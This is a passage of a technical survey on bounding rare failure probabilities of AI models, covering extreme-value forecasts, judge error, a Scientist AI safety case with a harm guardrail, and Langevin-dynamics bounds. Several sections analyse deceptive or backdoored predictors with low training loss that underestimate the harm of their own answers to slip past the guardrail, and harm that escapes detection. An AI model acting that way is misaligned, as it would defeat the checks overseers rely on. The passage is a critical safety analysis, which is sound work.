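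In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest failure probability among far more requests than they test. They use extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. In their version, if p is the failure probability of the riskiest request, −log p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. For example, if p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third each time, and the forecast is about 0.002 for 10,000 requests and 0.017 for 100,000. They fit this rule to the ten riskiest requests and tested it mainly on Claude models, mostly using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in place of a judge. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50,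 compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a log-normal fit. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets and drew on the same kind of requests, so the results don't cover users who change their behaviour or attackers who adapt. Eight of the ten authors worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

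### When the judge is wrong

All estimates of harmful behaviour depend on the judge's accuracy. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. A million answers will then contain about 100 false alarms and one real failure. The estimated rate is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about 100 times too high, and more samples would reduce the noise in this estimate but not its bias. Subtracting the false alarms would require knowing their rate to within 1%, which takes about 100 million harmless answers with reliable labels.

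False alarms could also affect the table of harmful requests. A judge with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of the requests had a flag, which suggests that the judge is better than that. If its false-positive rate were the same for every request, it could be at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ on Olmo's answers. The rate may be different for other models, and Angell and colleagues, who list judge error as a limitation, do not report it.

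Importance sampling can concentrate the error from false alarms in a few runs. Suppose the original model nearly always refuses a request and the variant refuses half the time, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, a run of 500 answers has a 2.5% chance of containing such a mistake, which would add 0.004 to the estimate. Estimates from runs without a mistake can be far below 10⁻⁴. The average over many runs is still too high by 10⁻⁴, but a person could remove most of this error by reading the few flagged answers with the largest weights.

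A tilted distribution can make the problem worse if the judge supplies the score, because the sampler favours whatever the judge scores highly. If false alarms are 100 times as common as real failures and get equally high scores, they make up 99% of the high-scoring texts at any tilt. The nonsense names in the children's stories are a harmless example of a sampler exploiting its score.

Missed failures usually matter less. If the judge overlooks a random fifth of harmful answers, the estimate is 20% too low, which is a small error compared with the others here. But if the judge never recognises a kind of harm, the estimated probability of that harm is zero however many answers the analyst draws. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection.

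## An upper bound on the failure region's mass in high dimension

Every sampling method so far can greatly underestimate the probability of failure if its samples miss one kind of failure. A theorem could avoid this by putting an upper bound on the mass of the failure region without searching it. Two papers from the summer of 2026 attempt this for model training. In both, the failure region F is the set of dangerous models, and its mass is the probability that training produces one of them.

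A team led by Yoshua Bengio published the earlier paper in June 2026. It is a safety case for a planned system called Scientist AI, meaning a structured argument that the system would be acceptably safe. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, describes Scientist AI in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as making honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own.

### Dangerous predictors among those with equal loss

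The core of Scientist AI is a predictor, which takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. Training compares its estimates with the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule, and the loss is zero only if they all match. Training doesn't depend on what happens after an estimate is released, so the predictor gets no reward for steering events.

Before the system releases any answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without that answer. If releasing the answer raises the estimated log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more, the guardrail withholds it. A predictor counts as dangerous if, judged by the ideal Bayesian answers, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm above a second limit even with the guardrail in place.

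The bound sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and uses two numbers:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the parameters are random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band, at any step.

At every step, the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor is then at most C_bad × R_shell. Suppose there are three bands, in which one, two and five predictors in a million are dangerous at the start, so R_shell is 5 × 10⁻⁶. If training at most triples the fraction in each band, then C_bad is 3 and no band ever has more than 15 dangerous predictors in a million. The total chance is an average of the bands' fractions, weighted by the probability that training gives each band. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the total is also at most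 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

### Why the fraction might be tiny

Bengio's team expects R_shell to be tiny because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor serving as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly makes its users ill would have to approve about 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The team describes the 1% as illustrative and points out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes a similar claim informally, that predictors with goals of their own fill an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors.

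The fraction is tiny almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. If one predictor in a million has a single flaw that causes all 10,000 errors, the fraction is at least 10⁻⁶.

The guardrail's own rule may be one such common cause. The team proposes starting the predictor with all its estimates near 50%, which they say makes wrongly low estimates of harm less likely. But the guardrail compares two estimates, and if both are near 50%, their difference is near zero and the guardrail approves the answer. If the predictor's estimates barely depend on the question, the guardrail would therefore approve every harmful reply in the chatbot example. Predictors like this have high loss, but R_shell is the maximum over all bands, so one band full of them is enough to make it large. An appendix to the safety case gives a version that keeps the bands separate and weights each one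 by the chance that training is in it.

The appendix also offers a geometric argument that doesn't need independent errors. It treats the predictors in a band as points on a sphere in D dimensions, where each point describes how a predictor's errors are distributed. The harmful pattern occupies k of the dimensions. For a random point, the share of the squared error that falls in those k dimensions averages k/D, and the chance that it reaches a larger share v is at most

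exp(−(D/2) × [v ln(v/(k/D)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − k/D))]).

With D = 1,000 and k = 10, the average share is 1%. The bound is 4 × 10⁻³² if a predictor is dangerous only when the share reaches 10%, but it rises to 0.14 if 2% is enough. So the argument works only if the harmful pattern makes up a much larger share of a dangerous predictor's errors than of a typical predictor's. The team also acknowledges that the bound weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions that the loss barely penalises, since a band extends furthest in those directions.

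### How much training could raise the fraction

The theorem requires C_bad to be finite, but a finite C_bad can still be too large for the bound to be useful. If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 10¹², the bound is 1.

The team argues that C_bad should be small because training contains no signal about the consequences of using a predictor. Dangerous predictors could still become more common within a band if they happen to share a feature that training responds to, such as large gradients or low curvature. The team suggests testing whether such features can distinguish a group of stand-ins for dangerous predictors from other predictors with the same loss. A feature that did this well would be a warning that C_bad could be large.

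The team acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly and suggests sampling predictors from a band, perhaps by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is Langevin training on random batches of data. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would not prove the claim, because by the rule of three, even 10,000 independent predictors without a dangerous one would only show, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous fraction in that band is below 3 × 10⁻⁴.

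### Objections that the safety case considers

A predictor might learn to change the world so that its predictions come true. The team replies that each training run uses a fixed dataset. The rules also forbid choosing between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them. This removes the direct incentive, but the problem could still arise by accident through C_bad.

Training might also produce a hidden optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own goal. The reply that this optimiser could only do harm through the same coordinated errors, which are rare and raise the loss, adds no new evidence. It assumes that these errors are rare, which the argument about R_shell has to establish.

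The answers might not reflect what the predictor has learned. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Scientist AI is supposed to write its reasons as sentences and assign each a probability, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. The team considers this only a partial solution, because some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

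Exact Bayesian answers are usually impossible to compute, and the data are finite. The team replies that approximation errors should show up as higher loss or greater uncertainty, and that the guardrail can allow for them with wider margins. Their analysis excludes deliberately manipulated training data.

### Oberman's model of the training process

The safety case leaves the training process abstract. Oberman's July 2026 paper models it with Langevin dynamics. With the training loss as the energy, the trained model is a draw from μ after mixing. Oberman bounds μ(F) directly, without estimating R_shell or the safety case's C_bad. The bound is static, so it doesn't cover the time before mixing is complete. Oberman also co-wrote the safety case and works at LawZero, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for each other.

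Under Langevin training, C_bad depends on both μ and the distribution of the initial parameters. The density of μ depends only on the energy, so it is nearly constant across a very narrow energy band, and the dangerous fraction of the band's probability is nearly the dangerous fraction of its volume. After mixing, a dangerous model is therefore about as likely as a safe model of equal loss. However, C_bad compares this dangerous fraction with the one at the start of training, and random initial parameters are not spread evenly over the volume of a band. If they seldom fall in the part of a band where F lies, C_bad can be large even though μ is nearly uniform over the band.

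In his examples, Oberman also uses the name C_bad for a different quantity, the largest mass F reaches divided by its mass at the start, taken over all loss bands together. His formulas for that ratio don't give the C_bad of the safety case.

### Deriving the static bound

The bound needs information about the energy's curvature and about F:

- **Smoothness.** The lowest energy is 0, at a point x*, and the energy never curves upward by more than L in any direction. It follows that U(x) ≤ L‖x − x*‖²/2.
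- **Energy gap.** Every point in F has an energy of at least Δ.
- **Volume.** For each energy level E, vol(E) is the volume of the part of F whose energy is at most E. The analyst needs an upper limit on it.

The mass of F is Z_F/Z, so an upper bound needs an upper limit on Z_F and a lower limit on Z. For Z_F, the derivation starts from an identity that holds for any energy u:

exp(−βu) = β ∫ exp(−βE) dE, integrated from E = u to infinity.

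It divides the weight of each point into thin layers, one for every level E above the point's energy. The layer at level E therefore contains exactly the points of F whose energy is at most E. Adding up the layers over all of F gives

Z_F = β ∫ vol(E) exp(−βE) dE, integrated from E = Δ to infinity.

This is known as the layer-cake formula. For Z, the smoothness condition means that exp(−βU(x)) is nowhere smaller than exp(−βL‖x − x*‖²/2), which is an unnormalised Gaussian. Its integral is (2π/(βL))^(d/2), and since β = 2/σ²,

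Z ≥ (πσ²/L)^(d/2).

Dividing gives the static bound:

μ(F) ≤ (L/(πσ²))^(d/2) × β ∫ vol(E) exp(−βE) dE.

The bound holds for any Gibbs distribution that meets the conditions, including distributions over noisy images or activations. The proof doesn't require U to be convex or to be a training loss.

To get an exponential form, Oberman assumes that the volume grows as a power of the energy above the gap, so that vol(E) ≤ C(E − Δ)^η for some positive constants C and η. The integral then has a closed form, and

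μ(F) ≤ K exp(−Ad/2), with

A = ln(πσ²/L) and K = C Γ(η + 1) (σ²/2)^η exp(−2Δ/σ²).

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(η + 1) equals η! when η is a whole number. If πσ² is greater than L, A is positive and the factor exp(−Ad/2) shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters d. The whole bound shrinks exponentially only if K doesn't grow just as fast.

### A small ball and a half-space

The simplest test is a case where the exact answer is known. The calculations below are not Oberman's. Let the energy be ‖x‖²/2 with σ² = 2. Then β and L are both 1, μ is the standard Gaussian, and πσ²/L = 2π ≈ 6.28, so A is positive.

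Let F be a ball of radius 1 in 20 dimensions. Its volume is 0.0258, and vol(E) can never exceed this. Even with no energy gap, the bound is

0.0258 / (2π)¹⁰ = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The true mass of such a ball centred on the minimum is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound is close. If the ball is instead centred at distance 5 from the minimum, its nearest point is at distance 4, where the energy is 8. The energy gap then contributes a factor of e⁻⁸, and the bound falls to 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁴.

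This guarantee is valid, but it has little to do with danger. The chance of ending in the unit ball around the safest possible model is also below 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, because in 20 dimensions the draws are spread over a shell with a radius of about 4.5, and any unit ball contains only a minute part of it.

Let F be the half-space of points whose first coordinate exceeds 3. The other coordinates are unconstrained, so the mass of F is the one-dimensional Gaussian tail probability, 0.00135, for every d. The energy gap is 4.5.

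| d | Factor from Z, (2π)^(−d/2) | Volume integral for the half-space | Mass of the half-space | Bound for the unit ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.0085 | 0.00135 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 0.00135 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁷ | 0.00135 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

Because the energy is exactly quadratic here, the static bound gives the exact mass if the analyst uses the exact volumes. But the volume integral grows exactly as fast as the factor from Z shrinks.

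A region that covers a fixed fraction of directions also keeps its mass in high dimension. Let F be a cone that contains 1% of all directions from the minimum, with the part inside radius 3 removed to leave an energy gap. The Gaussian is the same in every direction, and in 100 or more dimensions it has almost no mass inside radius 3, so the mass of F is about 1%.

These results contradict a remark in Oberman's paper about when the exponential form applies. He writes that C and η don't change with d if a bounded number of coordinates defines F, or if F covers a fixed angular fraction of the shell. One coordinate defines the half-space, and the cone covers a fixed fraction, but neither loses mass as d grows. He also lists a slab (the space between two parallel planes) as a region whose C grows with d, although one coordinate is enough to define it too. Under a Gaussian with independent coordinates,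 the mass of a region that depends on a fixed set of coordinates can't shrink with d, because the remaining coordinates don't affect it.

### The volume constant and the unit of length

The remark is wrong because C contains a d-dimensional volume, so its value depends on the unit of length. Measuring the same parameters in units ten times as large divides every length by 10 and every volume by 10ᵈ, and it raises the curvature L from 1 to 100. The loss and the Gibbs distribution don't change, but πσ²/L falls from 6.28 to 0.063, so A becomes negative and the condition for the exponential form fails.

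Changing the unit of length leaves the bound the same, because the change in C cancels the change in exp(−Ad/2) exactly. But if C is constant in one unit, it grows or shrinks exponentially with d in another, so calling C independent of d is meaningful only once the unit is fixed. Comparing the volume of F with the volume ℓᵈ of a cube with side ℓ = √(πσ²/L) avoids this problem. Oberman makes this comparison in his derivation, but then writes the bound in an exponential form that separates the two volumes again. For a ball without an energy gap in the Gaussian example, the ratio of the two volumes shrinks exponentially only if the ball's radius stays below about 0.61√d, or 61% of the shell's radius.

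Whether training is safe under this argument therefore depends on the shape of F. A hidden backdoor may constrain certain combinations of parameters while leaving many others free. In that case F extends far in the free directions and resembles the half-space more than the ball.

Requiring coordinated errors reduces the mass by an amount that depends on the number of errors, not the number of parameters. If ten independent coordinates must all exceed 3, the Gaussian mass is 0.00135¹⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²⁹, for any d of at least ten. If one shared cause moves all ten together, the mass rises to 0.00135. The fraction R_shell is sensitive to shared causes for the same reason.

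The lower limit on Z can also make the bound far too loose, because it is calculated as if the energy curved as steeply in every direction as in the steepest one. Suppose the energy in the ball example has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 19. The draws then spread out ten times further in those 19 directions, and the mass of a unit ball is below 2.7 × 10⁻²⁹, but the static bound is still 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

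The error accumulates over dimensions even when the curvature is the same along every axis. The Student-t distribution that Parulekar and Liu fit to activations has its largest curvature, 1.2, at the centre and flattens further out. The bound on Z is only 13% below the true value for one coordinate, but the errors multiply, so over 512 coordinates it is about 10³¹ times too small.

### The bound for small noise

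When the noise is small, Oberman uses distance instead of volume. This requires strong convexity, with an upward curvature of at least m in every direction. The argument has three steps:

1. Smoothness means that the energy cannot reach Δ close to the minimum. Every point of F is at least r₀ = √(2Δ/L) away from x*.
2. Strong convexity keeps most draws near the minimum. Their average distance from x* is at most √(dσ²/(2m)).
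3. The distance rarely exceeds its average by much. The probability that it does so by at least t is at most exp(−mt²/σ²).

If r₀ is greater than the average distance allowed in step 2, then

μ(F) ≤ exp(−(m/σ²) × (r₀ − √(dσ²/(2m)))²).

Otherwise the bound is 1. In the Gaussian example the bound becomes exp(−(r₀ − √d)²/2). The values below are for d = 100 and are also not from Oberman's paper.

| All of F lies beyond radius | Energy gap | Bound on μ(F) |
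|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 50 or less | 1 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 112.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The bound is uninformative unless F lies entirely outside the shell, which has radius 10. Beyond the shell, the bound is valid but loose. For example, all the space outside radius 15 has a mass of 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, about 290,000 times smaller than the bound.

The bound can be much tighter if we know where F lies, not only how far away it is. If F lies entirely behind a hyperplane at distance ρ from the minimum, its mass in the Gaussian example is at most exp(−ρ²/2), for any d. Oberman applies this bound to a ball far from the minimum. At ρ = 5, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. If F could surround the minimum, the same bound in 100 dimensions would require a distance of 15.

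Oberman also combines the bounds for large and small noise into one formula, exp(−A_eff d/2), where A_eff is the larger of A and 4mΔ/(Ldσ²). The separate bounds are safe to use, but the combined formula is wrong because it omits the constant K and the correction for the average distance. For the half-space in 20 dimensions, it gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, while the true mass is 0.00135. For everything beyond radius 15 in 100 dimensions, it gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁹, while the true mass is 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Oberman says his remark about C also applies to the combined formula, but a reader who uses the formula as printed would get a false guarantee.

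### What a large model would need

The small-noise bound helps only when the energy gap Δ between failures and the minimum is large compared with the noise. With equal curvature in all directions, Δ must exceed dσ²/4, which is the average amount by which the noise raises the loss above its minimum.

For a model with a billion parameters and an energy gap of 0.1, σ² must be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the steepest curvature is 100 times the gentlest, σ² must be below 4 × 10⁻¹². Training may well have noise this low, but the threshold falls as models grow.

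*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) finds a similar dependence on size for neural networks, without assuming strong convexity. Its bound on the probability that the loss ends at least ε above the minimum grows in proportion to the noise level times the number of parameters, divided by ε. To keep the same guarantee for wider networks, the noise level must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. Setting ε equal to the energy gap turns the probability bound into a bound on F.

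That bound uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that the loss reaches a threshold by the average loss divided by that threshold. In the Gaussian example with d = 100 and a gap of 112.5, Markov's inequality gives 50/112.5, or 0.44, while Oberman's bound gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Oberman's bound is much smaller because it relies on strong convexity, but the loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex.

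Oberman suggests reading strong convexity as a description of fine-tuning or late training, when the model stays near one minimum. The bound then covers only that phase and doesn't identify which minimum training reached. Weaker assumptions exist, but *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that most Langevin guarantees for neural networks either depend on inequalities with unspecified constants or apply only in special regimes. Without the constants, an analyst can't use such a guarantee to calculate a number for a particular model.

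### Failures that the loss does not detect

The energy gap requires every dangerous model to have a noticeably higher loss than the best one. Oberman formalises this with an alarm function, which is zero for the best model and rises with the severity of the failure. He assumes that a higher alarm value always implies a higher minimum loss. The theorem does not prove this assumption, which is about the failure and the training data.

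A backdoor can have little or no effect on a model's average training loss. If its trigger appears in one training example in a billion and adds 10 units of loss each time, the average loss rises by 10⁻⁸. If the trigger never appears in training, the loss doesn't rise at all.

The safety case requires questions about harm to carry a minimum weight in the loss, which is meant to prevent this. Suppose they carry 1% of the weight, a dangerous predictor gets one in 10,000 of them wrong, and each error has a loss of 2. The gap is then 2 × 10⁻⁶. With a billion parameters and equal curvature in all directions, the small-noise bound would provide no information about this predictor unless σ² were below 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

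A deceptive model with low loss violates the energy-gap assumption by definition, and Oberman says that no argument based on the Gibbs distribution can cover such models. In the safety case, he leaves them to the guardrail. But the guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the predictor it is supposed to check, so a deceptive predictor could underestimate the harm of its own answers. The safety case already counts a predictor as dangerous only if its harm gets past the guardrail, so it still depends on the claim that such predictors are rare.

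The volume part of the static bound still holds when the gap is zero, as the unit ball shows. Proving that deceptive models fill a small enough volume would therefore bound their mass after mixing, even if their loss were perfect. Neither paper proves such a volume limit for a real network.

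## What a sampler reports before it has converged

A static bound describes a sampler after it has mixed. Before then, the sampler's distribution at time t, ν_t, can give F far more or far less probability than μ does. Counting failures at that stage estimates ν_t(F) rather than μ(F), and running more chains for the same time doesn't correct the error.

### A failure region on the way to the minimum

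Oberman gives an example with one parameter. The energy is x²/2 and β is 1, so μ is the standard Gaussian. F is the interval from 4 to 6, and every run starts at 10. At time t, the position is Gaussian with mean 10e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t).

| Time | Mean | Variance | Mass of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.07 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| ln 2 = 0.69 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
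| 3 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| After mixing | 0 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

At t = ln 2, F has 75% of the probability, about 24,000 times its final value. (Oberman rounds this factor to 10⁵.) This temporary rise above both the starting and final values is called transient swelling. It happens even though the energy is convex and has only one minimum, because F lies between the start and that minimum, so every run passes through it.

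If the runs are training runs, swelling is a real danger, because stopping them at time ln 2 would produce a bad model three times out of four. If the aim is to estimate μ(F), swelling causes an overestimate that can persist after the visible signs of poor mixing are gone. At time 3 the variance is within 0.3% of its final value, but F still has seven times its final mass. At time 5 the mean is also nearly right, but the mass of F is still 33% too high.

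### How close the sampler must be

The chi-squared divergence measures how far a distribution ν is from μ:

χ²(ν‖μ) = ∫ (ν(x)/μ(x) − 1)² μ(x) dx.

It is zero when the two are the same. To see what it implies for F, write the error in the mass of F as an integral:

ν(F) − μ(F) = ∫ (ν(x)/μ(x) − 1) (1_F(x) − μ(F)) μ(x) dx.

Subtracting μ(F) from the indicator 1_F changes nothing, because ν/μ − 1 averages to zero under μ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the integral by the square root of χ² times the standard deviation of the indicator, which is √(μ(F)(1 − μ(F))). Therefore

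|ν(F) − μ(F)| ≤ √(χ² μ(F)),

and the relative error is at most √(χ²/μ(F)). If μ(F) is 10⁻⁹, a guarantee of 50% relative error requires χ² to be below 0.25 × 10⁻⁹ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

No bound based only on χ² could have a much looser requirement. Scaling μ up by 50% in F, and down elsewhere to compensate, gives a distribution with a χ² of almost exactly 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Most other distributions with this χ² have a smaller error in F.

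### Burn-in and dimension

The spectral gap m is the slowest rate at which differences from μ decay. In continuous time, for every start with a finite χ²,

χ²(ν_t‖μ) ≤ e^(−2mt) χ₀²,

where χ₀² is the divergence at the start. For a strongly convex energy, the gap is at least as large as the gentlest curvature. Combining this decay with the bound on F shows that the relative error is at most ε after a burn-in time of

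t = (1/(2m)) ln(χ₀² / (ε² μ(F))).

The dimension d enters through χ₀². When the coordinates are independent, 1 + χ² is the product of its values for each coordinate, so its logarithm grows in proportion to d. For example, if μ is a standard Gaussian and the start is a Gaussian around the minimum with variance 0.5 in each coordinate, 1 + χ₀² is 1.155 for one coordinate and 1.8 million for 100.

A different argument greatly reduces this dependence for strongly convex energies. *Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* (Chewi, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2021) restates a result of Vempala and Wibisono for energies that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, as all strongly convex ones do. With β = 1 and upward curvature of at least m, ln(1 + χ²) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt), so the burn-in depends on the logarithm of d. The table compares the two bounds with the exact time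 at which χ² reaches 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for this Gaussian start, with m = 1.

| Dimension | Spectral-gap bound | Log-Sobolev bound | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 18 | 25 | 6.2 |
| 3,072 | 232 | 28 | 7.0 |
| 1 billion | 72 million | 41 | 10.2 |

For a fixed μ(F), then, the burn-in grows in proportion to d because of the bound, not the sampler. But μ(F) may shrink exponentially with d, and then ln(1/μ(F)) grows in proportion to d under either bound. This growth also contributes to Oberman's burn-in, because he substitutes his static bound for μ(F). After his burn-in time, the sampler's mass on F is below twice the static bound, but not necessarily below twice μ(F), as he also writes.

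### A ceiling and a local relaxation rate

Oberman has another bound that needs no burn-in. Let M be the largest value of ν₀(x)/μ(x) anywhere. At later times this ratio is an average of its starting values, so it never exceeds M, and

ν_t(F) ≤ M μ(F) at every time.

The ceiling is useful only if M is small. A run that starts at a single point, as in the swelling example, has an infinite M. For the Gaussian start with variance 0.5, M is 2^(d/2), which is 32 in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in 100. With μ(F) = 10⁻⁹, the ceiling is a useful 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ in ten dimensions but an uninformative value of about a million in 100.

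The shape of F can also shorten the burn-in. With a quadratic energy, a distribution that is off-centre recovers at rate m, while one that is centred but too wide recovers at rate 2m. If F is symmetric about the minimum, a small shift of the distribution moves as much probability into F on one side as it moves out on the other. The mass of F therefore responds only to the faster changes. Oberman defines the local relaxation rate as the slowest rate that affects F, and works it out for three shapes under a quadratic energy:

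| Shape of F | Local rate | Effect on the burn-in bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around the minimum, inside the shell | 2m | Halves it |
| Distant ball | m, but the slow part is very small | Nearly halves it for a long time |
| Slice of the shell | m | None |

The most favourable shape is a ball around the minimum, but it is also the least relevant to safety because it contains the models with the lowest loss. A slice of the shell, where most of the probability ends up, offers no such advantage.

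A faster rate doesn't prevent swelling either, and only the ceiling limits the peak. In one dimension, the interval from 4 to 6 is a distant ball. The slow changes account for only 2.4% of its response, so the doubled rate dominates until about t = 3.7, but the interval's mass still rises to 0.75.

### Growth in many dimensions

Oberman also calculates how much the mass of a region can grow when the start is a spherical Gaussian cloud with variance σ₀² in each coordinate, centred on the minimum of a quadratic energy. Suppose F lies at distance B from the minimum, and let u = B²/(dσ₀²). The cloud's density at F peaks when its variance reaches B²/d. Dividing the peak density by the starting density gives the overshoot factor

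exp[(d/2)(u − 1 − ln u)].

For u = 2 and d = 100 this factor is 4.6 million, but it compares the peak mass of F with its starting mass, not its final mass. If F lies on the final shell, the cloud's variance moves steadily towards the value at which F has the most mass, so the mass of F rises towards μ(F) and never exceeds it.

With this start, the mass of F can swell substantially only if F lies between the starting shell and the final one. Suppose the variance grows from 1 to 4 in 100 dimensions, and F is a small patch at the distance where u = 2. When the variance reaches 2, F has 4.6 million times its starting mass and about 16,000 times its final mass. But the cloud stays spherical, so the mass of F never exceeds the fraction of directions it covers, and a patch covering a billionth of them never has mass above 10⁻⁹.

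That protection disappears when the energy curves more steeply in some directions than in others. If the starting variance lies between the smallest and largest final variances, Oberman's bound then multiplies the fraction by up to κ^(d/2), where κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. For κ = 1.1 and d = 1,000, this factor can reach about 5 × 10²⁰.

### A well the chain never enters

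Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and they happen easily when the energy has two wells. For example, U(x) = (x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, with a barrier of height 1 between them. Let F be the left half of the line, so that μ(F) = 1/2, and start the chain at 1, in the safe well.

The Eyring–Kramers formula, which *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends to other kinds of motion, gives the average time to cross from one well to the other. In one dimension, with the noise used here, it is approximately

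(2π / √(U″(well) × |U″(barrier top)|)) × exp(β × barrier height).

The curvatures are 8 in the well and −4 at the top of the barrier, so the time is about 1.11e^β. The last column assumes steps of size 0.01.

| β | Average crossing time | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 24,000 | 2.4 million |
| 20 | 540 million | 54 billion |

At β = 20, a run of 100 million steps has a 99.8% chance of never leaving the safe well, in which case it contains no failures. An analyst who treated the steps as independent draws and applied the rule of three would then conclude that the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁸, when it is 50%.

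If the failing well has little mass, the chain must run even longer. Over a long run, the chain spends a fraction μ(F) of its time in F. If a visit lasts 1,000 units of time on average and μ(F) is 10⁻⁹, visits are about 10¹² units apart, and estimating μ(F) with a relative error of 10% takes roughly a hundred visits.

Changing the sampler's dynamics may not speed up convergence much. *Langevin dynamics with general kinetic energies* (2016) reports simulations of a two-dimensional double well in which the time to reach the other well grew exponentially with β. Modified dynamics reduced the constant in front of the exponential but did not change the exponent.

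The ceiling is only an upper limit, so it does not reveal this error. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) points out that a start that follows μ within one of two equally weighted components has a χ₀² of at most 1, however far apart the components are. M is then at most 2, so no region ever has more than twice its final mass, but a region in the other component may have no mass at all.

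### Why two wells have a tiny spectral gap

Chewi and colleagues explain that exponential decay of χ² is equivalent to a Poincaré inequality. For β = 1, this inequality bounds the variance of any smooth function under μ by 1/m times the average of its squared gradient. A function that is 0 in one well and 1 in the other has a large variance, but it changes only near the barrier, where μ has almost no mass, so its average squared gradient is tiny. The inequality can therefore hold only if m is tiny too.

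For two equal wells, the gap is about 2 divided by the average crossing time. At β = 20, this gives a gap of 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. With χ₀² = 1, μ(F) = 10⁻⁹ and a relative error of 50%, the burn-in formula gives a time of 3 billion, or 300 billion steps of size 0.01.

Computing the gap numerically can also mislead. *Stochastic Counterdiabatic Driving via Biorthogonal Liouvillian Eigenmodes* (2026) confirms that the gap of a double well falls as exp(−h), where h is the barrier height relative to the noise. At h ≈ 36, the gap should be near 10⁻¹⁶, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve. The program instead returned rounding errors of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹³, which would make the sampler look at least a thousand times faster than it is.

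Oberman's bound still holds for energies that aren't convex if the analyst replaces m with the true gap. For a strongly convex energy plus a bounded disturbance b, he uses a result by Richard Holley and Daniel Stroock, which guarantees a gap of at least

m exp(−β × (max b − min b)).

With a range of 1 and β = 20, the guaranteed gap is m times 2 × 10⁻⁹. In many dimensions, the guaranteed gap can be far below the true gap. Suppose each of 1,000 independent coordinates has its own disturbance, with β times its range equal to 0.1. These products add up to 100, so applying the result to the whole energy reduces the guaranteed gap by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Applying it to each coordinate separately reduces the gap by a factor of only e^0.1, because independent coordinates together mix as fast as the slowest one.

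Sampling is this slow for some high-dimensional energies. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026) describes random landscapes used in physics, in which the spectral gap is exponentially small at low temperature. The number of possible routes between distant wells grows exponentially with dimension, so the formula for a single barrier cannot determine the crossing time alone.

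### Finite steps and the Metropolis correction

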